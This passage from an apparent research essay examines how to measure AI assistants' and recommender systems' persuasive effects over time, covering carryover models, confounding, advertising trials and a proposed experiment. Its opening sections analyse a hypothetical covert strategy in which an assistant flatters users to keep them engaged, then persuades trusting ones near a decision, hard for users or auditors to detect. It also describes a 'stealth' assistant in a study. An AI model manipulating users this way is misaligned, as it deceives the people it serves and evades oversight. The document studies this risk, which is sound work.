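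An operator could also look for people who are easy to persuade in general. Carrillo and colleagues used participants' background, personality, trust in AI and engagement to predict how much they said a conversation had changed their opinion. The prediction accounted for about a third of the variation (an R² of 0.34). Participants reported more change if they trusted AI more or were more agreeable, more extraverted or more inclined to enjoy thinking. However, agreeable people may report more change out of politeness. The operator would also need to know whose opinion an argument would change, and the study predicted only self-reported change.

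The evidence on retention suggests a patient strategy in which the assistant would mostly agree with its users, which keeps them talking, and would argue only when someone trusted it and was close to a decision. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies increased users' trust and dependence. None of these studies tests the full strategy, and it might work less well than the arithmetic suggests. *Tailored to you* cites earlier research which found that fitting political arguments to a person's background or starting opinion had only a small effect. That research varied the content of the argument but not its timing or who received it. The stealth assistant in the basic-income experiment also had a small effect, but it looked for a suitable topic rather than a receptive person,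 so neither result shows how well the full strategy would work.

Users would find such targeting hard to notice. Nadia's assistant would be helpful for months, then one afternoon give her persuasive advice that happened to fit what she was already considering. Comparing experiences with a friend would not help much, since the friend's assistant might never have raised the subject. An auditor who tested the system with new accounts could also miss the targeting, because the operator would have no history to base it on.

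### What feedback does to the data

Feedback from either source makes usage logs harder to interpret. Suppose Nadia's conversations follow m(t) = m0 + κs(t) exactly, with a φ of 0.8, a β of 0.1 and a κ of 1.5. Her ratings approach a level 50 points above her baseline, and the remaining gap shrinks by 5% each week. They would follow the same path if the assistant had no effect, her φ were 0.95, and her interest were rising by itself towards that level. The extra conversations would then be only a result of her growing interest. No amount of such data would be enough to distinguish the two explanations. That requires conversations that occur for reasons unrelated to her propensity.

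Follow-up surveys have a milder version of this problem. If participants can ask their own assistants about the subject after an experiment, some of the effect that remains a month later comes from those conversations, so the survey measures something closer to φ + βκ than to φ. That figure may be more useful for predicting what happens in ordinary life, but a modeller who uses it and also adds the later conversations to the adstock would count them twice.

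Targeting distorts the estimate of β, as it may have done in the insurer's records. The assistant will seem more persuasive than it is if it mainly tries to persuade people who are about to say yes anyway, and less persuasive than it is if it concentrates on reluctant users.

Estimates also go wrong when users leave. Suppose an assistant argues for electric cars with 100 people. Sixty move 10 points toward its view and stay, while 40 do not move, become annoyed and switch to a competitor. The average effect is 6 points, but the average calculated from the remaining users' logs is 10. If the annoyed users had moved 5 points the other way before leaving, the true average would be 4, and the average from the logs would still be 10.

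## Recommender systems and changing preferences

Recommender systems deliver far more touches than assistants, but each touch is much smaller. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform where a typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. That adds up to more than 6,700 watched videos over eight weeks. In the same length of time, the stealth assistant in the basic-income experiment argued its side in 1.2 conversations per person.

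The platform also records a response to every touch, because each video fills the screen and the user has to watch it or swipe it away. The system chooses later videos partly from those responses, so feedback between a person's state and their next touches can occur hundreds of times a day. However, the responses show what people want to watch, which may differ from what they believe. For example, Nadia could watch every video about electric cars because they infuriate her.

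### When repetition lowers interest

Adstock with a positive β implies that exposure makes people more favourable, but a song can also become tiresome. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, treat satiation as a hidden state that builds with exposure and fades without it. For one item, let u(t) be 1 if the system shows it in period t and 0 if not:

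s(t) = φ[s(t−1) + u(t−1)] + z(t−1)

enjoyment(t) = b − λs(t)

Here b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, λ sets how much satiation spoils it, and z is random noise. Without the noise, satiation is:

s(t) = φu(t−1) + φ²u(t−2) + …

This is adstock without the current period, with a sensitivity of −λ. With b = 3, φ = 0.5 and λ = 3, enjoyment falls from 3 to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.4 over four consecutive showings. After three periods without the item, enjoyment recovers to 2.6.

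If all items have the same three parameters, the best plan is to rotate through them. If the parameters differ, it can be better to hold back a favourite until the user's interest recovers. A recommender that does this well rarely repeats an item quickly, so its logs contain little information about satiation. The learning algorithm in *Rebounding Bandits* therefore begins by showing each item repeatedly to estimate the parameters, which somewhat reduces the user's enjoyment.

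People can tire of a subject without changing their minds about it. A viewer may swipe past a fiftieth video about electric cars and still order an electric car, so a model of persuasion needs separate states for interest in a subject and propensity to act.

### Familiarity, surprise and a return to baseline

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into equations for how a user's preferences change. It represents the user's preferences p and each item v as lists of numbers, one for each feature of the content, such as how much it is about sport.

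The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the model, each item moves preferences a fraction a of the way towards itself:

p(t+1) = p(t) + a[v(t) − p(t)] = (1−a)p(t) + av(t)

Preferences are then a weighted average of everything the system has shown, which is the normalised adstock of Jin and colleagues with a retention rate of 1−a. But t counts items, not weeks, so an old item loses influence only when the system shows new ones. The simulations by Curmei and colleagues use a = 0.1, which gives a half-life of 6.6 items. Someone who watches 120 videos a day would watch that many in minutes. For a half-life of three weeks at that daily rate, a would have to be about 0.0003.

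The psychological evidence comes from much simpler material than political videos. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people saw pictures of invented products, and each extra exposure raised their attractiveness ratings of the product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

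Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change. With μ as the baseline, the equation is:

p(t+1) = p(t) + h[μ − p(t)]

This is how influence fades in a carryover model when there are no touches. Combining it with mere exposure gives a model close to the adapted one for assistants, with a retention rate of 1−a−h. If a is 0.1 and h is 0.01, a system that keeps showing one item pulls preferences 91% of the way from the baseline to that item.

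Some of the evidence cited for this equation fits satiation better. People's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings, and their liking for a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute of listening. Both declines happened during exposure, but the equation predicts the same drift whatever the system shows.

The third effect is operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them. Here the update depends on surprise, q, which compares the latest rating with a weighted average of earlier ones:

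p(t+1) = p(t) + a|q(t)| × [sign(q(t))v(t) − p(t)]

An item that is better than expected pulls a user's preferences toward it, and one that is worse pushes them away. (The paper's printed formula for surprise subtracts the new rating from the average, which would reverse these effects, but its explanation clearly supports the direction given here.) The model does not reduce to adstock, because the same item can have either effect depending on what came before it. In simulations, enjoyment raised expectations until an ordinary item disappointed the user, interest collapsed, and the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and regard them as a prediction to test on a real platform.

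Satiation and familiarity can also act together. Suppose Nadia sees one video about electric cars a day for ten days. Each video adds 1 point of familiarity and 3 points of satiation on the day she sees it. The daily retention rate is 0.95 for familiarity and 0.5 for satiation.

| Day | Familiarity | Satiation | Net effect on interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | +2.9 | −5.3 | −2.4 |
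| 10 | +8.0 | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| 17, a week after the last video | +5.6 | 0.0 | +5.6 |

An analyst who looked only at the first three days would conclude that the videos were putting her off. A single adstock cannot fit this pattern because its effect never changes sign.

### Predicting what a new recommender would do

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to model how preferences change, instead of choosing an equation. The network takes the lists of items a user has received and the choices the user made, and estimates the user's current preferences. An assumed choice rule, related to the logistic curve, turns those preferences into the probability of picking each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network to make the predicted choices match the real ones.

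The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a list, the choice rule picks an item, and the cycle repeats with that choice added to the history. To judge the result, Carroll and colleagues ask how much users would have enjoyed the same items with their original preferences, or with those they would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random.

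They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the long run had an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that maximised only immediate engagement. Judged by the users' original preferences, however, its items scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-term recommender's. The long-run recommender had gained engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Adding a penalty for such shifts cut its engagement score to 5.28 and raised its score under the original preferences to 6.21.

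These results show that the method can work, but they don't show that real recommenders behave this way. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences, and they assumed that users drift towards preferences they expect to be convenient. Curmei and colleagues object that the paper doesn't discuss whether that assumption suits recommender systems. The network also underestimated the preference shift it was meant to detect. It estimated the long-run recommender's score under the original preferences as 1.28 instead of −0.08, although it still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one.

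A random recommender is a doubtful baseline too, because it also influences people. If the mere-exposure effect is real, random videos would pull Nadia's tastes towards the average video, and the method would count her resulting loss of interest in electric cars as natural.

### Different histories, identical treatment

The cleanest field test of a learned change in user behavior comes from Google's search advertising. Showing more ads immediately changes how many people click, which hides any slower change in their willingness to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to separate the two effects. Two randomly assigned groups see different ads, typically for about three months, and then both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from the ads they saw earlier.

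This method gives an answer only at the end, so they added a second group, made up of different people each day, who see the new ads for that day only. On day 60, for example, both groups see the new ads, but the first has seen them for two months and the second has almost always seen the old ones. Comparing the two groups every day tracks learning as it happens.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's likelihood of clicking moved gradually to a new level. Exponential curves with one common rate fitted these shifts reasonably well, as adstock would predict under constant exposure. According to Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, relevant ads that led to good pages made people more likely to click on later ads, while poor ads taught them to ignore later ones. In a carryover model, ad quality determines the sign of β. Google later halved the number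 of ads in its mobile search results over two years.

The measurements are averages over many people, so they cannot show whether individuals learn at the same rate. The experiments also tracked browser cookies, which people delete, so the users still tracked may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicts the results so well.

### Carryover in the recommender

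Identical treatment is harder to arrange on a personalised feed, because the system has also learned from the two groups' different histories. The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In spring 2022, the video platform had 28 celebrities record short messages telling viewers to go to bed. For one week, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one of the videos.

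In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treatment group received at least one reminder, a clip of under thirty seconds that told people to sleep, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the boost had ended. The clip itself probably did not persuade people to stay up. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos for them to discover that they liked such videos. Their response to the reminder revealed this interest, and the system began to recommend more of them.

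If that is right, most of the carryover was in the recommender's estimate of the users, and their tastes need not have changed. An analyst who fitted an adstock model to hours of use would mistake that stored estimate for a lasting effect on the users. The opposite explanation is harder to exclude than the paper suggests. Some people may have acquired a taste for celebrity videos while the recommender merely followed their clicks, which would also have changed the mix of videos in their feeds. A stronger test would end by showing both groups the same fixed list of videos for a period.

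A feed's content can also change without any change in the person using it. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) followed accounts that researchers had seeded with particular interests. For accounts seeded only with climate change or vaccines, the share of videos on those subjects fell markedly over time, while accounts seeded with US politics kept receiving many political videos. Someone reading a log of Nadia's feed might therefore mistake a change made by the platform for a loss of interest on her part.

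### Twenty-three minutes of recommended videos

Experiments on attitudes have to survey people as well as log their clicks. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four real recommendations, up to five videos in all. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while for the other half they were split evenly between the two sides.

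The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Attitudes barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on an index from 0 to 1, but nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. In the fourth experiment, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than sequences that stayed equally extreme.

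This is good evidence against rapid radicalisation but weak evidence about β for a single video. A change of 6 to 12 points over four choices is at most half a video per person. Assigning moderates a conservative first video instead of a liberal one did shift their attitudes when the later recommendations were slanted the same way. The experiments covered only one session, with an average of 23 minutes of viewing. An algorithm that changes half a video per session could still have a noticeable effect over hundreds of sessions if the effects add up.

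### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A longer experiment on a real platform did find an effect on attitudes, but only in one direction. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The treatment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

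| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

None of the effects in the last column is clearly different from zero. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how strongly they disliked the other side.

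Plain adstock cannot produce this asymmetry, however slowly effects fade. In each comparison, the two groups differ only in their last seven weeks of exposure, so the influence of earlier exposure cancels out. Switching the algorithm off should therefore subtract the same 0.12 that switching it on adds. The confidence interval for switching it off runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a change of that size. A saturation curve could explain the result if effects also faded very slowly, because long-standing users would then stay near the ceiling during the seven weeks without the algorithm.

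Gauthier and colleagues found a more direct explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed as well, so users keep seeing them after the algorithm is off, until they unfollow those accounts. Each post's effect on a person's attitude could fade with a half-life of three weeks, and the attitude could still never return to its old level, because new posts keep replacing what fades.

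The size of the change in follow lists supports this account. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in the chronological feeds of those who had not. The algorithm's direct effect, measured by comparing the two feeds for the same user, was only 2.9 points. If influence is proportional to the share of conservative posts, about three quarters of it would remain after the algorithm was switched off. Attitudes would then fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is at the edge of the range consistent with the data. The 9.0-point estimate is uncertain (interval 2.6 to 15.5) because few participants installed the browser extension that recorded their feeds.

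People had chosen their original feed, so the two groups may also have responded differently for other reasons. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics. The groups may still have differed in personality, since people who bother to choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they read. Switching the algorithm on and then off again for some of them, while recording whom they followed, would separate the two explanations.

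## Separating the assistant's effect from the user's own inclination

Nadia's failing car made her both ask about electric cars and want one, so a carryover model fitted to her log would overstate her assistant's influence. Advertising researchers have measured how large such errors can be by comparing estimates from non-experimental data with the results of randomised trials.

### A positive estimate from an assistant with no effect

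Suppose Nadia's assistant has no effect on her, so the true β is zero. Only the faults in her old car raise her rating. She has one conversation about electric cars for every five points a fault adds, and 70% of her extra interest carries over from one week to the next.

| Week | What happens to the car | Points the fault adds | Conversations | Rating | Adstock at φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
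| 1 | A warning light comes on | 5 | 1 | 45.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | It breaks down | 10 | 2 | 53.5 | 2.70 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 1.89 |
| 4 | The garage quotes a high price | 5 | 1 | 51.6 | 2.32 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 48.1 | 1.63 |
| 6 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 45.7 | 1.14 |

An adstock model with a baseline of 40, a φ of 0.7 and a β of 5 fits all six ratings to within rounding. An analyst who had only the conversations and the ratings would conclude that each conversation added five points. More weeks of data wouldn't correct this if Nadia kept responding to faults in the same way. A complete record of the faults wouldn't help either, because faults and conversations always rise together. The record would help if some faults occurred without a conversation, for instance while she was on holiday.

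The order of events also does little to separate the assistant's effect from the user's own inclination. If Nadia knows that her car faces an inspection in April, she may start asking the assistant questions in March. Her questions then come before her rating peaks, even though the inspection causes both.

### What randomised trials revealed about advertising

*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a one-day display campaign on Yahoo's home page. People who saw the ad searched for the brand about twice as often that day as usual. But searches rose almost as much in a randomly chosen control group that saw an unrelated ad, so the ad itself increased searches by 5.1%.

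They call the error activity bias. People have to be online to see an ad, and those who are online more on a given day also do more of everything else online. In another of their experiments, people who watched a video promoting Yahoo visited Yahoo's sites much more that day, but so did people who watched a political ad instead. An assistant's logs would show the same pattern if a user spent a free evening planning a holiday, asking about electric cars and booking a test drive, even if the assistant had no influence on the booking.

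The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Heavy Yahoo users saw more of one large retailer's ads but bought less from it, whether or not they saw the ads. Comparing people who saw the ads with people who did not therefore suggested that the ads reduced purchases, by three times as much as the experiment found they increased them.

Better data on each user may not be enough to separate the two. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested this with 15 randomised trials at Facebook. They set aside each trial's control group, estimated the effect from the remaining users as an ordinary advertiser would, and compared the estimate with the trial's result. For one retailer's campaign, the trial found that the ads raised purchases by 73% among people who saw them. Comparing those people with users who did not see the ads gives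 216%. (The paper prints 316%, which is the first group's purchase rate as a percentage of the second's, not the increase.) Matching users on age and gender gave 222%. With the richest set of user data, five more elaborate methods gave between 37% and 100%.

That campaign was one of the easier cases. For another campaign, the trial measured an increase of 2.4%, and the closest of the other estimates was 1,306%. For a third, the true increase was also 2.4%, but most methods made the ads appear to reduce purchases by roughly 6% to 14%. An advertiser without a trial would not know which case applied.

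*Close Enough* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 facts about each user. The better of its two methods, double machine learning, uses one model to predict who receives the ad and another to predict who buys, then relates the two models' prediction errors. The other method compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. The table gives each method's median estimate of the increase.

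| Outcome | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Comparing similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The published version, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer's *Close Enough* (2023), reports a median error of 62 percentage points for the final steps, compared with a median true increase of 6%. The researchers blame missing data more than poor methods, because Facebook does not keep the details of each auction that decided who saw an ad.

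An assistant's logs may be better than Facebook's data in one respect, since users often explain why they are asking, though Nadia may never mention that her car is failing. But her inclination affects her touches more directly than a Facebook user's does, because she chooses when to talk about cars, while Facebook's users did not request the ads.

With real logs, an analyst can't check an estimate against the truth. *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend* (Heusch, 2026) therefore simulates three years of weekly sales for a retailer with three advertising channels, whose true retention rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Spending responds to demand, as it does in real companies. Budgets follow recent sales, and a bidding rule spends more after strong weeks. Spending on Meta ads also averages €73,300 a week when a promotion is due within three weeks, compared with €40,900 otherwise.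 Controlling for past sales doesn't remove this promotion pattern, because the spending comes before the demand, like Nadia's questions in March. An analyst can fit a model to the variables a retailer would have and compare the estimates with the true values.

A version for assistants would also need to include the feedback loop in which a persuaded user asks for more. Heusch's bidding rule leaves this out because it responds to sales before the effect of advertising is added.

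### Brands that an assistant recommends

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, tried to isolate an assistant's effect without an experiment. They work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures how assistants affect shoppers. Their data link people's web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each brand an assistant named, they compared the user's behaviour in the next seven days with that in three earlier weeks.

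| Within seven days, the user | Usual rate | After a recommendation | Change | Change after a neutral mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 points | +1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 points | +1.1 points |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 points | +0.3 points |

These figures cover only people who had not searched for the brand or visited its pages in the week before the mention. This matters because many mentions are of brands people already use, as in a reply about downloading a Netflix film. Across all mentions, visits to the named brand's site were already 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the mention.

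Activity bias appeared here too, with even visits to news, social media and video sites rising by at least 8 points in the days after a conversation. To rule out a general burst of browsing, Iannelli and Ai looked at rival brands that the same reply had not named. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brand. The effect was smaller, at 3.4 points, when the assistant had brought up the brand unprompted.

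This makes it unlikely that busy days or existing customers explain the whole result. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that it does not rule out a sudden interest in one brand. If a colleague praises an electric car over lunch, Nadia may ask her assistant about it that afternoon and search for it that evening, with no earlier trace of that interest in her browsing.

The comparison with unnamed rivals has another weakness. Assistants presumably recommend brands that are well known or suit the question, and a shopper might have found those brands and overlooked the unnamed rivals without asking. Likewise, people who receive a recommendation may be closer to buying than people who receive a passing mention, so the gap between those two columns need not reflect the strength of the touch.

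In the study, searches rose by 6.6 points after recommendations from ChatGPT and by 1.5 points after those from Gemini, but there was no clear difference among people who used both. The larger rise for ChatGPT seems to come from differences between the two assistants' users.

The study did not observe purchases, and the company did not disclose the panel's size. A seven-day window also gives no estimate of φ. I would treat the 4.3 points as a plausible upper figure for searches that a recommendation caused within the week, because an unknown share came from users' own plans. A company that runs an assistant could separate the two by having it choose at random among equally suitable brands to recommend.

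### Randomising for weeks, or at each opening

The simplest remedy is to randomise how the assistant behaves with each person for several weeks, as Velez and colleagues did with basic income. Cars then fail just as often in both groups, so car failures cannot explain a difference in average ratings. That difference is the intention-to-treat effect. It includes the effect of any extra conversations that the early ones led to, so it measures the effect of a policy for the assistant rather than the β of one touch.

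A micro-randomised trial gives a closer estimate of β. It randomises the assistant's behaviour at every suitable moment, so each person contributes many comparisons. Researchers developed these trials to test health prompts on phones, but the steps are easy to adapt. Software detects an opening, such as Nadia mentioning her car. It then draws a random number to decide whether the assistant will argue for an electric car or answer neutrally, and records the probability it used. The researchers ask for a rating soon afterwards and compare ratings from openings where the assistant argued with ratings from those where it did not. Because the draw is random, it doesn't depend on why Nadia mentioned her car, even if she did so because it was failing.

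Ratings taken weeks later show how much of the effect remains. Counting later openings measures κ, the strength of the feedback, because any difference in how often people return to the subject must come from the draw. But a touch can still affect what happens at the next opening. If the assistant argues half the time, many users in the comparison have already heard part of the case, so the trial estimates the effect of one more touch on people with similar histories.

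The large number of openings can make such a trial very precise. In the basic-income experiment, 1,422 people had about 18 openings each. If ratings moved by 0.6 standard deviations from week to week for unrelated reasons, randomising half of those openings would give a standard error of about 0.0075. An effect of 0.05 per argument would be easy to detect if the assistant argued at every opening where it was assigned to. But the stealth assistant argued at only about one opening in fifteen, so the average effect per opening would be about 0.003, too small to detect.

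### Encouragement designs and scaling by exposure

Researchers who have no control over an assistant's behaviour can still influence how often people ask it questions. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose some users to receive a prompt, such as a suggested question about electric cars on the home page. Velez and colleagues used such prompts to raise exposure, but their study was not an encouragement design because they gave the prompts to every group instead of randomising them.

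Many people ignore the prompt to ask the assistant, and some would have asked without it. Researchers therefore divide the difference in outcomes between the prompted and unprompted groups by the difference in their exposure to the assistant, as Velez and colleagues did with basic income.

This division requires the exclusion restriction as well as random assignment, meaning that assignment affects the outcome only through exposure. A home-page question about electric cars could violate this restriction by making people think about electric cars even if they never click. If some people would have been exposed without the prompt, the division also requires monotonicity, meaning that the prompt does not discourage anyone from asking. The result then applies to people who were exposed only because of the prompt, who may be less interested in the topic than those who ask unprompted.

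The exclusion restriction was slightly doubtful in the basic-income experiment too, because some people encountered a mention of the policy but no argument for the assigned side. If those mentions changed anyone's opinion, the estimated effect on people who encountered an argument includes the effect of those mentions.

The choice of divisor is also a problem for a carryover model. Dividing the difference in ratings by the share of people who had any touch gives the effect of all their touches together. Estimating β requires dividing by the difference in average adstock, which depends on φ. Suppose the encouraged group has one extra touch per person every four weeks, and its ratings are 3 points higher after eight weeks. That implies a β of 2.9 points if φ is 0.8, and 1.8 points if φ is 0.95. Comparing the groups at only one time isn't enough to determine which is right.

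### Why controlling for the current attitude goes wrong

Comparing people whose ratings are the same now, in order to account for inclination, removes the influence of past conversations that the analyst is trying to estimate. Suppose a conversation raised Nadia from 40 to 50 last week, and Omar was at 50 for other reasons. If both keep 80% of their distance from 40, both will be at 48 next week. The earlier conversation then seems to have had no effect, although Nadia would be at 40 without it. This comparison can capture only the effect of the newest conversation.

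Controlling for the current rating can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose everyone starts at 40, a random half have a conversation that adds 10 points, and half of each group have a failing car, which adds 10 points for as long as it keeps failing. The people now at 50 either had the conversation and have a working car, or did not have it and have a failing one. A week later, the conversation's effect has faded to 8 points, so the first group is at 48 while the second is still at 50. Comparing the two groups makes the conversation appear to have lowered ratings by 2 points.

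Adjusting for ratings taken before the first touch doesn't cause this problem, because no touch could have affected those ratings. It also makes the estimates more precise.

### Weighting people by how likely their touches were

Sometimes a user's current attitude is both an effect of past touches and a cause of later ones. Ignoring the attitude leaves confounding, but controlling for it removes part of the effect of past touches. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a drug changes a patient's condition, which then affects the next prescription. They use marginal structural models, which weight patients instead of holding their condition fixed.

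Suppose 100 of 200 people, chosen at random, have a conversation about electric cars in week 1. By week 2, 60 of them are interested in buying one, compared with 20 of the other 100. Then 75% of the interested people have a second conversation, compared with 25% of the uninterested people. At the end, interested people rate an electric car at 60 and uninterested people rate it at 40, with 10 points more for anyone who had the second conversation.

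| Conversations | People | Plain average rating | Weighted average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 55 | 66.4 | 62 |
| Week 1 only | 45 | 46.7 | 52 |
| Week 2 only | 35 | 58.6 | 54 |
| Neither | 65 | 41.5 | 44 |

The true effect of two conversations is an increase of 18 points. Comparing plain averages gives 24.8 points, while controlling for the user's interest gives 10, because it removes the part of the first conversation's effect that comes through interest.

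To find it, the analyst estimates each person's probability of having the week 2 exposure they in fact had, given their interest beforehand, and weights them by one divided by that probability. An interested person who had the second conversation counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people. One who did not counts as 1/0.25, or four people. In the weighted data, interested people are no more likely than others to have a second conversation, but the first conversation's effect on interest is still there. The weighted averages fit a simple formula:

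average rating = 44 + 8 × (conversation in week 1) + 10 × (conversation in week 2)

In carryover terms, β is 10 and φ is 8/10, or 0.8.

Weighting the logs works only if the analyst has recorded everything that affects both the second conversation and the final rating. Methods that rely on the same assumption gave badly wrong answers even with Facebook's thousands of variables, so I would not trust weighted logs without a trial to check them. Weights can also become so extreme that the result depends heavily on a few users. If 98% of interested people ask again, each person who doesn't counts as 50 people.

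### A study from start to finish

To fit a carryover model, a study has to vary the number and timing of touches, which a comparison of one persuasive assistant with one neutral assistant does not do. The following design varies both, using open persuasion.

The researchers recruit people who rate the statement "my next car should be electric" at 50 or below and collect three weekly baseline ratings from each person before any treatment. For the next six weeks, everyone has one ten-minute conversation a week with the same assistant. The researchers randomly choose the weeks in which it argues for an electric car. In the other weeks it discusses something unrelated, so every group spends equal time with the assistant. The predictions below are in points above the control group and use a β of 10 and a φ of 0.8.

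| Group | Weeks with an argument | Day after the week 6 conversation, if effects add up | Same day, if each argument only restores the first effect | Six weeks later, if effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Late | 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Both | 1 and 6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Weekly | 1 to 6 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The late group's effect measures β, and dividing the early group's effect by it gives φ⁵. If effects add up, the effect in the "both" group should equal the sum of the effects in the early and late groups. The weekly group tests the same assumption over a longer run, where wear-out would be easier to see.

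Participants then go twelve weeks without touches and give ratings after weeks one, three, six and twelve. If they bring up cars, the assistant answers neutrally and the researchers count how often this happens, which shows whether persuasion led to more questions. This period also tests whether the effect fades at two speeds. After twelve weeks, a constant φ of 0.8 would leave the weekly group 2.5 points above the control group. If 15% of each touch's effect lasts, the difference would be about 11 points. For the late group, which had only one touch, the predicted differences are 0.7 and 2.1 points, which are much harder to tell apart.

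A random part of each group should answer only the first and last surveys, to show whether the weekly question itself changes ratings. Purchases need a different schedule. Lewis and colleagues show that adding a week to a running total of sales improves precision only if that week's effect is more than about half the average so far. With a φ of 0.8, the total is easiest to distinguish from zero after about six weeks, and later weeks mostly add noise.

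The sample size depends on the hardest of the main tests, which is whether the "both" group falls 3.3 points short of the sum. This test compares one effect with another, so it involves the noise in four group averages instead of two. The standard errors in the eight-week experiment imply that adjusting for earlier ratings left about half a standard deviation unexplained, or roughly 12 points out of 25. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) works out sample sizes for this kind of comparison between advertising campaigns. Here, an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall requires about 420 people per group. At the eight-week experiment's 81% response rate, that means recruiting about 520 per group. Recruiting 600 would leave some room for later dropouts and bring the total to 3,000. If β were 3 points instead of 10, the study would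 need about eleven times as many people.

Even then, φ would be fairly uncertain. With data from the early and late groups alone, it could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.86, a half-life of two to four and a half weeks. Ratings from the period without touches would narrow that range.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should simulate the study. They would generate data for 3,000 people with known values of β and φ, including noisy ratings, dropouts and failing cars, then fit the model, and repeat this a thousand times. The estimates should centre on the true values, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain them. Some simulations should set β to zero, to check that the model does not find an effect where there is none. Others should break the model's assumptions, for example with two speeds of fading, to check that the planned tests detect the violation. The researchers could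 also fit the same model to simulated logs in which people ask more when they are interested, to see how far off the estimates would be without random assignment.

The researchers should also publish in advance which results would count against the model. They could fit it to the first four groups and use it to predict the weekly group's ratings. They would reject the model if the weekly average fell well outside the predicted range or if the "both" group showed a clear shortfall. They would also reject it if the effects faded at different rates in the late and weekly groups, because a single φ implies that both effects shrink by the same proportion each week. If answers to an unrelated question, such as support for a new airport, also shifted, that would suggest that the assistant had changed how people answer surveys instead of what they think about cars.

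### Consent and covert treatment

Experimenters have a reason not to tell participants exactly what an assistant will argue, because knowing this can change how they respond. Velez and colleagues' consent form mentioned possible persuasion but not the assistant's instructions about basic income. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt from full review. The platform alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could step in.

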